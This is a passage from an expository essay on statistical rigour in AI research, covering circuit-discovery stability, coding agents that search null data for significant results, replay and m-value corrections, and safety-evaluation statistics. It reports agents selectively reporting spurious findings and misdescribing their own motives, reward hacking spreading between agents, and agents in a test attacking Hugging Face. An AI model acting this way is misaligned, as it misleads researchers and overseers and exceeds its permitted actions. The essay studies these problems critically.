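Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers repeat every search on at least 100 resampled datasets and report the average overlap. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, which corresponds to two circuits of equal size sharing 89% of their connections. They also distinguish instability from non-identifiability, where several circuits would fit equally well even with unlimited data. More data or better estimates may reduce instability but can't resolve non-identifiability.

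### When the faithfulness score favours the worse circuit

A more careful search helps only if better circuits get better scores. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this on pairs of circuits with the same number of connections. They calculated each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts by comparing its output probabilities with the full model's. On another 100 prompts, they counted how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model or, in the greater-than task, a correct answer. The faithfulness score misranks a pair if the circuit with the lower count scores better.

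Among circuits found in ordinary language models by four automatic methods, the worse circuit had the better score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. The average loss in these cases was only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points, and some of them are probably due to chance. If two circuits disagree on 3 of 100 prompts, the gap between them has a standard error of about 1.7 points. If they are equally good, the one with the lower count will have the better score about half the time.

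Chance can't explain the results of a second experiment, in which Geng and colleagues swapped some components of published circuits for others and compared the altered versions. A score based on setting activity to zero misranked 53.4% of the greater-than pairs, with an average loss of 25.5 points, while a score based on resampling misranked 4.4%.

Geng and colleagues blame the ablation when the score favours the worse of two circuits. Ablation replaces the signals that a circuit's components receive from the rest of the model with signals they would never normally receive. A circuit can score well because it works well with these artificial signals. To test this explanation, they selected 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original signals, trying up to 50 random selections of signals for each pair. For 96 of the pairs, at least one selection made the score favour the better circuit,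 both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones.

This is good evidence that the replaced signals contribute to the misranking. The 96% is harder to interpret, because 50 attempts give many chances to reverse a close ranking. A natural comparison would be how often the same procedure overturns a correct ranking. Which circuit counts as better also depends on an ablation, since Geng and colleagues always counted matching answers under resampling. Part of the misranking under zero ablation is therefore a disagreement between two kinds of ablation. If the score consistently favours the wrong circuit, repeating the search with more data would only confirm the choice, but repeating it with a different ablation could reveal the problem.

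### Running every defensible analysis

A researcher looking for a circuit has to choose a search method, a type of ablation and a measure of faithfulness, among other things, and each choice usually has several reasonable options. Researchers in other fields handle this analytic flexibility with multiverse analysis, which the guide *Multicurious* (2026) describes as running all plausible versions of an analysis, or a sample of them, and reporting how robust the findings are.

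In August 2026, a researcher working alone published a preregistered multiverse analysis of the IOI task in GPT-2 small. The EU's AI Act motivated the study because it requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems reach decisions, and circuits are an obvious source of evidence. The study tested whether two competent analysts using the same model and software would file the same statement. The researcher varied seven choices, taking every option from a published implementation, for a total of 15,840 combinations. A fixed program turned each resulting circuit into a standard statement of its properties, including its size and the layers it occupied. Only 7,561 combinations produced a statement.

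| Pairs of analyses compared | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| All | 73.2% |
| Same measure of faithfulness | 59.4% |
| Same circuit size, with size left out of the statement | 27.1% |

The most common statement came from 41.1% of the analyses, so an analyst who picked one combination at random, ran it once and reported the result honestly would probably reach a different statement. Correcting for multiple tests would not help, because this analyst ran only one test.

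Much of the disagreement is about size. Size was not one of the seven choices: a threshold rule, fixed in advance, determined how many connections each circuit kept. The study also put random circuits through the same program:

| Connections in the circuit | Analyses | Disagreement between discovered circuits | Disagreement between random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 to 200 | 1,449 | 34–58% | 64–73% |
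| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 or 2,000 | 692 | 51–57% | 0% |
| 5,000 or 10,000 | 2,692 | 0% | 0% |

Pooled across sizes, discovered circuits of the same size disagree about 27% of the time, compared with about 42% for random circuits with the same mix of sizes. The searches therefore find something more consistent than noise. Discovered circuits disagree less often than random ones at sizes up to 200 connections, but more often between 500 and 2,000. Large random circuits are spread so evenly over the model that they all lead to the same statement, so their agreement is not informative.

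The 27% also combines very different results for small and large circuits. Nearly nine in ten of the same-size disagreements are between circuits with ten connections, while circuits with 5,000 or more always agree. Accuracy rose with size from 51% to 95%, and choosing between the two names at random would give 50%. An analyst who checked accuracy would discard most of the tiny circuits before writing any statement. The study shows that published settings can lead to conflicting statements, but 73.2% is probably too high an estimate of how often careful analysts would disagree.

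The study compares its disagreement rates with limits set in advance and computes no p-value across the settings. The researcher listed the settings rather than drawing them at random, so there is no chance process on which to base a p-value. The analyses also share one model and one task, so they aren't independent observations. If they were treated as independent, adding a choice with two harmless options would double the sample and shrink the p-value without adding evidence about the model. There is also no useful null hypothesis to reject, since a single pair of conflicting statements already disproves the claim that settings make no difference. Because the analyses cover only one model and one task, the narrow 95% confidence interval around the 73.2% (72.5% to 73.8%) doesn't measure how much the figure would change with another model or task.

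The study covers one model and one task, so it can't settle how common the problem is. Its author has preregistered a smaller version on another model, Pythia-160M, but had not run it by publication. More than half of the planned combinations produced no statement, and the losses were uneven, so some measures of faithfulness carry more weight than others. One of the seven search objectives in the software didn't run on this task. The software also lacks some defensible options. Adding them would lower the disagreement rate if they mostly led to the most common statement, so their absence doesn't make the rate a lower bound, contrary to what the study claims.

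### Different circuits, same computation

Two circuits that share few connections may still do the same thing. In the two-unit network, keeping only A and keeping only B gave identical outputs. Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that many differences between discovered circuits do not change what the circuits do.

In one study, researchers used a task in which a model sees a series of words, then the beginning of the series again, and has to supply the next word. They varied only how common the words were in the model's training data. They ran three searches for each of four frequency bands and a mixed control, in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and obtained 75 circuits. Circuits for rare words had more connections than those for common words, and the connections were different. A researcher could easily have concluded that the model handles rare words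 by a separate mechanism.

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested each circuit on the words it wasn't built for. Connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most frequency bands were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within a single band also returned different connections each time. They suggest this happens because the search removes connections one by one, and when two routes can do the same job, a small difference in the data determines which one it removes first.

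Finding no difference in function could also mean that the tests were too weak. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small models to use one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by direct ablation that the rules relied on different components in six of the models. Their original procedure also detected the difference in these six. They also report the power of their main comparison, which few papers on circuits do. It had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, so it could have missed smaller differences.

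The August study answers the objection by comparing its circuits' answers example by example. Two circuits were both right or both wrong about 60% of the time, hardly more than expected from their accuracy alone. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. The circuits make different mistakes, so they aren't interchangeable.

This is a fair reply for the collection as a whole, but it is weaker for the accurate circuits, which matter most. Circuits that barely beat guessing will have unrelated errors whatever the model does. The accurate circuits agreed on up to 92% of examples and led to the same statement, even though their few errors seldom coincided. Bayat Makou and colleagues also changed the words and kept the search method and its settings fixed, while the August study changed the method and kept the task. A more direct test would run the August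 study's accurate circuits on varied inputs, with a measure of statistical power.

Even if the objection is right, some claims about circuits remain unsupported. If two circuits in different layers reproduce the behaviour equally well, a researcher can conclude that either is sufficient for the task, but not that the model performs the task in one rather than the other. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search for a circuit and keeping only the connections that most runs select. Their 75 searches and the associated tests took about 736 GPU-hours on models that are small by current standards.

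## AI agents that search data for a significant result

Coding agents are language models that open files, write and run programs, and use the output to decide what to do next. Such an agent can run hundreds of analyses and report only the best one, whereas the August circuit study ran thousands and reported how much they disagreed. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) tested what coding agents do when a dataset contains no real effect.

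The data came from 100 simulated trials of an imaginary employment programme. Each trial had 2,000 participants, a random half of whom entered the programme. Nine outcomes, such as earnings and health, were recorded after six months and again after twelve. The programme affected none of them. The prompt said the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding" to motivate its next study. It invited the agent to compare outcomes, dates and groups of participants, and to discuss how exploratory the finding was.

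| Agent | Leads with a significant finding | Tests mentioned in the report (median) | Applies a correction | Opening gives the corrected p-value | Opening says the finding fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 90 | 58% | 7% | 1% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 312 | 100% | 25% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 342 | 100% | 7% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 378 | 96% | 10% | 54% |

The last four columns cover only the reports with a significant lead finding.

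The individual tests were sound. Programs that Luna wrote in a companion experiment gave significant results on only 4.1% to 5.9% of new datasets without an effect. The false positives came from choosing among many tests. Nine outcomes at two dates make 18 tests, and 18 independent tests would produce at least one false positive 60% of the time. Splitting the participants into groups adds many more tests. About 76 independent tests would raise the chance of a false positive to 98%, and Luna mentioned a median of 90 tests per report.

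The prompt invited a search, so these figures don't show how often agents mislead people who ask a narrower question. More than half of Claude's reports of a significant result opened with a warning that the finding failed, for instance after a correction. A program that collects only the p-value would miss this warning.

### Replaying the agent

Nobody can list the analyses that an agent might have chosen on different data. But unlike a human analyst, an agent can start again with no memory of its first attempt. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to measure how much its choice depends on the result:

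1. The agent analyses the full dataset, reports a p-value p, and saves its chosen analysis as a program.
2. The researcher draws many random subsamples of the data and runs the saved program on each. A subsample is favourable if its p-value is at most p, and unfavourable otherwise.
3. Fresh agents receive the original prompt and one subsample each, some favourable and some unfavourable.
4. Each fresh agent picks its own analysis and then compares it with the original one. The two match if they have the same statistical model, including the population and outcome, and the same null hypothesis.
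5. With a for the share of matches on favourable subsamples and b for the share on unfavourable ones, the researcher calculates

corrected p = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

If a and b are equal, the agent's choice doesn't depend on the result, and the p-value doesn't change. If the agent picks the analysis only when the result looks good, b is zero and the corrected p-value is 1.

In one application, Gunsilius and colleagues gave Luna the data from David Card and Alan Krueger's 1994 study of fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which had raised its minimum wage, and neighbouring Pennsylvania, which had not. They asked for the most statistically compelling finding it could justify. Luna reported that the minimum-wage increase had raised employment by about three full-time-equivalent workers per restaurant (p = 0.025). In the replays, it chose the same analysis on 12.6% of favourable subsamples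 and 7.2% of unfavourable ones.

The formula can be checked by counting. If the minimum wage had no effect, about 252 of 10,000 datasets would give a p-value this small by chance. Luna would report this analysis on 12.6% of those, or about 32, and on 7.2% of the other 9,748, or about 701. So 32 of the 733 datasets on which Luna would report it (4.3%) would give a p-value this small. The corrected p-value is therefore 0.043, about 1.7 times the original. Allowing for the limited number of replays, it could be as high as 0.052, so the finding narrowly misses significance.

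Two stronger OpenAI models gave corrected p-values of 0.051 and 0.053. Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no selection, and in 97% of its replays it did not lead with the most statistically compelling result. It mentioned Card and Krueger in 19% of sessions, so it may have been relying on prior knowledge of the study, but the result was almost the same after the researchers disguised the data. But it led with a significant finding on 74% of the datasets with no effects, so its behaviour on one task does not reliably predict its behaviour on another.

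An agent's account of its own motives is also a poor guide. In a second application, on immigration and support for the welfare state, Luna described its extra regressions as a "breadth check" and not a choice driven by results. In the replays, however, it picked its analysis on 15.8% of favourable subsamples and only 6.4% of unfavourable ones. The p-value rose from 0.012 to 0.030, which is still significant.

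### Performance and cost

The correction brought false positives down to roughly the intended 5%, at some cost in power:

| Who chose the analysis, and on what data | Significant as reported | Significant after replay |
|---|---|---|
| A simple program choosing among six outcomes, no effects | about 22% | 4.2% |
| Luna, simulated trials, no effects | 98.0% | 5.1% |
| Luna, data from three published studies with a fake treatment | 97.1% | 5.9% |
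| Luna, simulated trials, employment raised by 6.2 points | 100% | 49.5% |
| Luna, simulated trials, employment raised by 9.6 points | 100% | 87.9% |

The procedure left 11 false positives in the 201 datasets without effects that Luna analysed across two experiments, which is consistent with a true rate of about 3% to 10%. In 19 of the 99 simulated trials with no effects, the original analysis was never chosen in the replays, so the procedure had nothing to calculate and treated the finding as not significant. This rule accounts for some of the low false-positive rate.

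A test of employment planned in advance would have found the smaller effect 79% of the time, compared with 50% for the replay method. Running Luna's saved program on a fresh dataset of the same size would have found it 68% of the time, and the larger effect 98% of the time. If a second dataset is available, using it therefore has more power than replay and requires running only one program once.

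Replay is expensive because the agent must repeat its whole search each time. In some experiments, the search took up to 157,000 times as long as running the chosen analysis. The simulations used 240 or 640 replays per finding, and the minimum-wage application used 3,000. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) reports a price of about $1.68 per run for a different agent and task. At that price, correcting one p-value would cost about $400 to $5,000.

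### What the correction assumes

Researchers can measure how an agent's choice of analysis varies only if the agent chooses the same analysis often enough. Given a prompt such as "find me something interesting", the agent may choose a different analysis on every run.

The agent's choices on a subsample also have to resemble its choices on the full data. The agent might notice a modest effect on some other outcome among 2,000 participants but not among 200. More replays would then only give a more precise estimate of the wrong correction. The proof assumes that each subsample is a tiny share of the data. Each subsample contained 10% of the data in the simulated trials, but 37% of the restaurants in the minimum-wage application and 35% of the countries in the immigration application. The simulations with agents therefore support those two corrected p-values less than they appear to.

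The most restrictive assumption in practice is that the prompt doesn't depend on the data. If someone reads a dull report and tells the agent to try again, the replays can't correct for that selection. Gunsilius and colleagues deliberately exclude this case because a human can't be reset. They also assume that the agent describes its analysis accurately and that its code is correct. Replay corrects only for selection, so if countries with more immigrants differ in other ways that affect support for welfare, the corrected p-value is as misleading as the original.

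### Why the agents' own corrections fail

Most of the agents corrected for multiple tests without being told to, so replay seems unnecessary. On the minimum-wage data, Sol counted the 26 specifications it had run and applied the Holm correction, which raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70.

Sol's count of 26 tests depends on the data. Sol counted from 6 to 194 tests on subsamples of the same data, and from 12 to 1,252 when the researchers shuffled the state labels. A valid family of tests has to include every analysis the agent would have reported on other data, as Gelman and Loken argued about human researchers. Sol's replays reported 129 different analyses, so its list of 26 was too short to guarantee a valid correction. Even so, a Bonferroni correction for those 26 tests makes the finding non-significant, and a correction for 38 tests raises its p-value from 0.027 to 1.

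The agents also applied their corrections inconsistently. They always returned an uncorrected p-value as the result, and few reports gave the corrected value near the beginning.

Finally, the corrections reduce statistical power. In 49 simulated trials with a real effect on employment, Sol reported the same analysis each time. It corrected for 18 tests in 40 of the trials and made no correction in the other nine. The effect stayed significant in 30 of the 49. It stayed significant in 39 under an idealised version of replay, which corrects for how often Sol reports this analysis when there is no effect. This version used fresh simulated datasets instead of subsamples. Three of Sol's 30 significant results stayed significant only because Sol had not corrected them, and their p-values were in the same range as those of the nine results that only the replay correction kept.

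### Agents with opinions

Agents can also search for a result that supports a particular conclusion, rather than for a small p-value. Miao and colleagues gave agents a one-paragraph persona with a belief about the question, such as being for or against immigration, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. The four questions concerned the effects of immigration on public support for welfare programmes, coffee on health, social media on teenagers' mental health, and the balance between two groups of gut bacteria on body weight. Each agent fitted 100 models in ten rounds and chose one to report. The study ran 20 agents for each of two personas on each question, producing 160 reports.

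On every question, agents with opposing personas reached different conclusions from the same data. On immigration, the gap between the two groups' average estimates was 0.020, or 72% of the gap between human research teams with opposing views. Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, removing any real link with welfare attitudes. The gap was still 0.008, two-fifths of its original size.

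In the logs, the two groups' results were nearly identical in the first round and then diverged. Estimates were usually negative when agents analyzed how many immigrants live in a country, but tended to be positive when they analyzed how many arrive each year. The pro-immigration agents used the second measure more often. Most agents then chose to report a model that suited their persona better than their average model did.

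These agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the effect seems to be absent from later models. When Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment, 22 of 37 reports from Sonnet 4.6 had a significant result in the direction of the persona, but none from Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna did. However, Luna found something significant in 98% of the trials with no effects, so an agent can ignore the opinions in its prompt and still search for a small p-value.

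### Would a reviewer notice?

Another AI model reviewed summaries of the 160 reports and passed 86% of them as free of major methodological errors. Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics rated 40 of them, with three reviewers for each. Of those 40, 78% received a pass from at least two reviewers. Miao and colleagues conclude that the main problem is selective reporting of sound analyses.

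The reviews support the claim that this kind of selection is hard to spot. They are weaker evidence that the analyses were sound, because the reviewers rarely agreed on which ones were flawed. The AI reviewer and the human majority gave the same verdict in 70% of cases. If the AI's pass rate on those 40 reports was also about 86%, the two pass rates would produce about 70% agreement even if the verdicts were unrelated. The reviewers also saw only a summary of each analysis, with about as much detail as a published paper would give.

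Each run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. A researcher with $100 could therefore run about 60 complete analyses and publish the most convenient one, which most reviewers would probably accept.

### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose using the same cheap runs to expose this. They pool every model that agents with different personas tried on a dataset, discard those that fail review, and see where a reported result falls among the rest. The m-value is

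m = 2 × the smaller of (share of results at or below the reported one, share at or above it)

A p-value measures how often chance alone would produce a result this extreme if the same analysis were run on other datasets. An m-value is the share of other reasonable analyses of the same data that would produce a result this extreme. For the immigration question, the comparison set contained 4,392 models and cost about $100. One human team had reported a negative effect 12.2 standard errors from zero, which has a p-value of practically zero and an m-value of 0.03. Sampling error can't explain that result, but hardly any of the agents' analyses gave one so extreme. Among all the human analyses, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if researchers had picked at random from the agents' models.

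A result with a low m-value is unusual but not necessarily wrong. If most analyses share a flaw, an analysis that fixes it will look extreme. A high m-value is also not evidence of a real effect. The comparison set depends on the personas as well. Adding agents with strongly anti-immigration personas would make negative results look more ordinary, even with the same data.

Luna's immigration finding shows how the two approaches differ. Its m-value was 0.23, which means many other analyses gave similar results. But in replay, Luna was about 2.4 times as likely to report the finding when it looked this favourable as Luna was overall. Both can be true, because an agent can choose to report a result for its p-value even if the result is typical of what agents find.

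### When the data come from an AI model

The agents in these experiments analysed data about people, but an agent comparing two AI models can similarly choose among benchmarks, types of question, prompts and sampling settings, much as Luna chose among outcomes and groups. Miao and colleagues suggest using m-values for model evaluations, where the conclusion can depend on which benchmarks the evaluator picks.

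The percentages probably won't hold for other agents or newer models, because they differed widely between agents on one task and the persona effect disappeared within a generation of models.

Replay should work for a benchmark with many independent questions, as long as groups of related questions stay together. It is of little use for comparing two training methods with five runs each, because five runs can't be divided into useful subsamples.

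The bigger difference, however, is that researchers who study AI models can usually generate new data. If an agent reports that a model gives worse answers to prompts with spelling mistakes, the researcher can keep the agent's program, write new prompts, and run the program on them once. In the employment simulations, this method had about a 5% false-positive rate and more power than replay. It requires no assumptions about how the agent searched, only that nobody changes the program after seeing the new result. Replay makes most sense when new data are unavailable or cost more than several hundred agent runs.

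### Gates inside automated research systems

Some systems let agents do everything from the first idea to the finished paper. The software can then include a statistical check that work must pass before it continues. *OmniScientist* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with separate agents for ideas, experiments and writing. Ordinary code, not a language model, controls when work moves from one stage to the next.

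After the experiment, the code checks that a program ran, that the data came from disk, and that every reported number appears in a program's output. If the agent reports two or more p-values, the code corrects for all the tests run, including those the agent has since demoted. The main finding must come from analyses the evidence supports. Unsupported analyses that aren't the main finding stay in the system's log. After a null result, the agent has to think of another idea, at most twice.

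Leaving failed analyses out of the paper doesn't invalidate the correction, because the failed tests still count towards it. If an agent runs 20 tests and only one is still significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 20, that test's p-value means the same whether or not the paper mentions the other 19.

The gate stops the agent from forgetting to correct for the tests it has run, but it counts only what it is set up to treat as a test, which leaves at least three gaps. First, if the count starts again with each new idea, three ideas with no real effect behind them give a 14% chance of at least one false finding. Second, the agent looks at raw data before it forms a hypothesis, and a count of p-values doesn't include that look. In one case the agent noticed that the lungs in X-rays of children with pneumonia looked mottled, turned this into a number, and tested it. The better protection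 there was a held-out set of images, on which the difference was just as large. Third, as with Sol's correction, the count includes the tests the agent ran but not the ones it would have run on other data.

The omissions do more harm outside the paper itself. A reader who thinks the family of tests was too narrow can't recalculate anything, and another researcher may repeat a failed experiment. OmniScientist saves a full log of each run, so publishing the list of tests with the paper would solve this with little effort. The system does report some unfavorable results. Of the 13 runs that Li and colleagues list with their verdicts, seven supported the hypothesis, five were mixed and one refuted it.

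The main evaluation doesn't measure how many false findings get past the gate. Two language models scored the finished papers, and Li and colleagues note that the check on where numbers come from doesn't directly change the text they read. A more direct test would give the system datasets with no effects, as Gunsilius and colleagues did with their agents, and count the papers that report a discovery.

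### Preregistering for a model that doesn't exist yet

Ordinary preregistration relies on the data not existing yet. But when a language model produces the data, for example by labelling texts, a researcher can try dozens of prompts first and preregister the one that worked. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) suggests that researchers try out the method on current models, preregister the prompt, settings, analysis and a list of eligible model families, and then run the study on the first eligible model released afterwards. In the period studied, the average wait for such a model would have been about two weeks.

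They tested this on two tasks with known answers, using 20 models and 11 combinations of prompt and settings. In one task, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by AI, and the researchers assumed that none were. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of daily food diaries and picked the day with fewer calories, which should be the second day about half the time. A combination counted as a successful manipulation if the model labeled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or picked the second day at least 53% of the time.

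In the first task, 17 of 23 manipulations (73.9%) failed on the next model, as did 32 of 44 (72.7%) in the second. Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. Six of the seven manipulations that worked on the last model before their preregistration failed on the first model after it.

The low threshold explains most of the 27% that got through in the food task. A fair coin gives 53 or more heads in 100 flips 31% of the time, and an ordinary significance test would have required 59%. Across all valid combinations of model and settings in the published results, 24% reached the threshold, nearly as many as the 27% that reached it again after succeeding once. So searching for a good prompt gave the researcher almost no advantage on the next model, which is the purpose of the protocol. Some manipulations did carry over in the peer-review task, where 26% of the successful ones worked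 again, compared with 12% of all combinations.

The protocol suits research that uses a language model as a measuring instrument. It is harder to apply to research about a particular model, because the next model is a different subject. Gunsilius and colleagues found the persona effect again when they reran Sonnet 4.6, but not when they tested Sonnet 5.5. If someone had preregistered a test on the next model only, the effect would have looked like a chance finding, when it was a real property of the older model. Running the fixed analysis on new data from the older model as well would show whether the effect was due to chance or specific to that model.

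### Trying to refute, and giving up too early

Every method so far limits the damage when an agent searches for results that support its hypothesis. Researchers can also tell the agent to search for the experiment most likely to prove the hypothesis wrong. OmniScientist partly does this. Its code rejects any idea that doesn't state what result would count against it, and the experiment has to include controls.

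In its best example, the agent noticed that some recordings labelled as noise in an earthquake catalogue looked like real events. It built a detector and set the threshold so that about 1% of artificial recordings would trigger a false alarm. If the labels had been right, the detector should have flagged about 1% of the recordings labelled as noise, but it flagged 163 of 750 (21.7%). This is much better evidence than a search for the most striking recordings would have been, because the claim could easily have failed this test. The agent also reported that its second hypothesis, about the type of instrument, was wrong.

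Repeated attempts to refute a claim also create a multiple-testing problem. An agent that puts a true claim through twenty tests at the 0.05 threshold will probably see it fail at least one by chance, just as a lab that tests twenty useless changes will probably find one that appears to help. An agent that drops a claim at the first failure will therefore discard many real effects.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues saw agents drop marketable claims in favour of negative results, the opposite of what Luna did with the employment trials. Some of their collaborators thought the agents had given up too early. The two findings are compatible, since Luna was asked for something compelling, and agents seem to respond strongly to what a task appears to call for.

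An agent that abandons an idea after one experiment with 50% power discards half of the real effects it tests, and a gate that examines only positive findings won't catch this mistake. OmniScientist stops each program after 150 seconds, which limits the size of its experiments, and then treats a null result as a reason to move on. Before an agent abandons an idea, the code could require it to show that the experiment had a good chance of detecting the smallest effect worth knowing about.

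## Safety evaluations, where a missed danger may cost more than a false alarm

Safety evaluators test AI models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and usually hope to find nothing. Finding nothing is reassuring only if the test would probably have detected a real problem. When a research agent drops a true idea after a weak experiment, science loses one finding, but when a safety evaluator misses a real danger in the same way, a company may release a model that it should have held back.

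### A trial with nine successes

In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to an essay published by METR (2026), which evaluates AI models. People worried that chatbots could now give beginners laboratory skills that could be misused. The research group Active Site tested this in a randomised trial, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

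The trial had 153 participants with little laboratory experience, who worked through 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. A random 76 could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The staff who assessed the work didn't know which group each participant was in. The preregistered main outcome was completing all three core tasks.

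Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded. A one-sided test of whether the models helped gave p = 0.759. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from models cutting beginners' success rate by about three quarters to models multiplying it by about two and a half.

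Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, a difference they could detect with 90% power using about 75 people per group. The tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. At the success rate observed in the internet group, they estimated the power at about 36% if models double the odds of success and 73% if models triple them. Even these figures look optimistic, since an exact calculation for the test they used, Fisher's exact test, gives about 24% and 59%. With five successes in the internet group, the model group would have needed 13 to reach significance, since 12 would have given p = 0.064.

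The trial would therefore probably have missed a doubling. Detecting a doubling from a base rate of 6.6% with 90% power takes about 350 people per group.

Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks in an unplanned Bayesian analysis. They estimated that models multiply success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that models help at all. Judging by the width of the interval, the probability that models more than double success is about 13%. For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls the results "a positive trend", which seems fair.

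The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps into which the researchers divided the tasks. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones.

On one task, growing cells, p was 0.059 for all participants and 0.025 for those who attended nearly every session. Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing four tasks, and neither result would meet the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0125. A safety evaluator has a reason to leave the correction out, because correcting makes a real danger easier to miss. The uncorrected result is then a warning worth following up, but it does not establish an effect.

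The trial is evidence against very large effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners worked on biology problems at a computer, and access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper reports that they were 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5. The trial's confidence interval excludes a gain of that size on the core laboratory sequence.

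### Putting the burden of proof on safety

In an ordinary test, the null hypothesis is that the model gives no help. A small study is more likely to miss help that the model does give, so treating a non-significant result as proof of safety favors small studies. The tests of circuits in GPT-2 had the same problem.

Drug researchers face this problem when they want to show that a cheaper drug is not much worse than the standard one. They use a non-inferiority test, which reverses the burden of proof:

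1. Before the study, choose a margin, the largest harmful difference that would be acceptable.
2. Take as the null hypothesis that the true difference is at least that large.
3. Claim safety only if the data reject this hypothesis.

At the 0.05 threshold, the third step means checking that the one-sided 95% upper limit on the harm is below the margin. An equivalence test checks both directions and passes if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between a lower and an upper margin. A safety evaluator normally needs only the one-sided version, because the concern is whether a chatbot makes beginners better at a dangerous task.

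Applying the reversed test to the trial's main outcome gives these approximate p-values:

| Null hypothesis | p-value | Conclusion at the 0.05 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Models do not help | 0.76 | Help not shown |
| Models at least double the success rate | 0.07 | Doubling not ruled out |
| Models at least triple it | 0.01 | Tripling ruled out |
| Models multiply it by five or more | below 0.001 | Fivefold gain ruled out |

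With a margin of two, the trial shows neither danger nor safety. Active Site designed the trial to detect a benefit and set no safety margin, so these calculations came after the fact. An evaluator who chose the margin after seeing them could reach either conclusion.

The margin should depend on how much harm a given gain would do, which statistics can't determine. One guide is Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, whose forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold gain. An evaluator who sets the margin at fivefold can call the mid-2025 models safe in this respect, but one who would worry about a twofold gain can't. The trial doesn't cover later models.

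Strict margins require large trials. If models make no difference and 6.6% of beginners succeed with or without one, a trial needs about 500 people per group for a 90% chance of ruling out a doubling of the success rate.

A non-inferiority test also doesn't protect against sloppy work that makes the groups look alike. If people in the internet group secretly use chatbots, the difference shrinks and the models look safer. In an exit survey, four of the 76 admitted to occasional use, and leaving them out changed none of the conclusions. Tasks that are too hard also make a margin stated in percentage points easier to meet. If hardly anyone succeeds in either group, the difference has to be small, however much the models would help slightly better prepared people.

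### No failures in n runs

Many safety tests have no comparison group. For example, an evaluator might run a model 300 times and never see the forbidden action being tested for. The ordinary confidence interval is useless in this case, as it is for a perfect benchmark score.

A better limit comes from asking how high the true rate could be without making this result surprising. If the model misbehaves with probability p on each independent run, the probability of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

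(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

| Clean runs | Rates above this are ruled out |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A model that misbehaves once in a thousand runs has a 74% chance of passing a 300-run test without a single failure. If customers then run it a million times, it will misbehave about a thousand times. One failure in n test runs raises the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

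The bound assumes independent runs, which is no longer a safe assumption for AI agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If agents can see each other's work, 256 clean runs from one network may provide little more evidence than a single clean run. Evaluators may also wrongly think their agents are isolated. In a July 2026 cybersecurity test, about 1,200 supposedly separate OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

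The evaluator also has to recognise misbehaviour. If the detector catches only a share s of the cases, the limit becomes 3/(n × s), so 300 apparently clean runs with a detector that catches half rule out only rates above 2%. Efroni (2026) points out in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspectors and language-model judges can both be unreliable, and instead builds loopholes into programming tasks so that software can detect whether an agent used them. This makes detection reliable for the planted loopholes, though not for others that an agent finds.

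### Twenty-five scenarios

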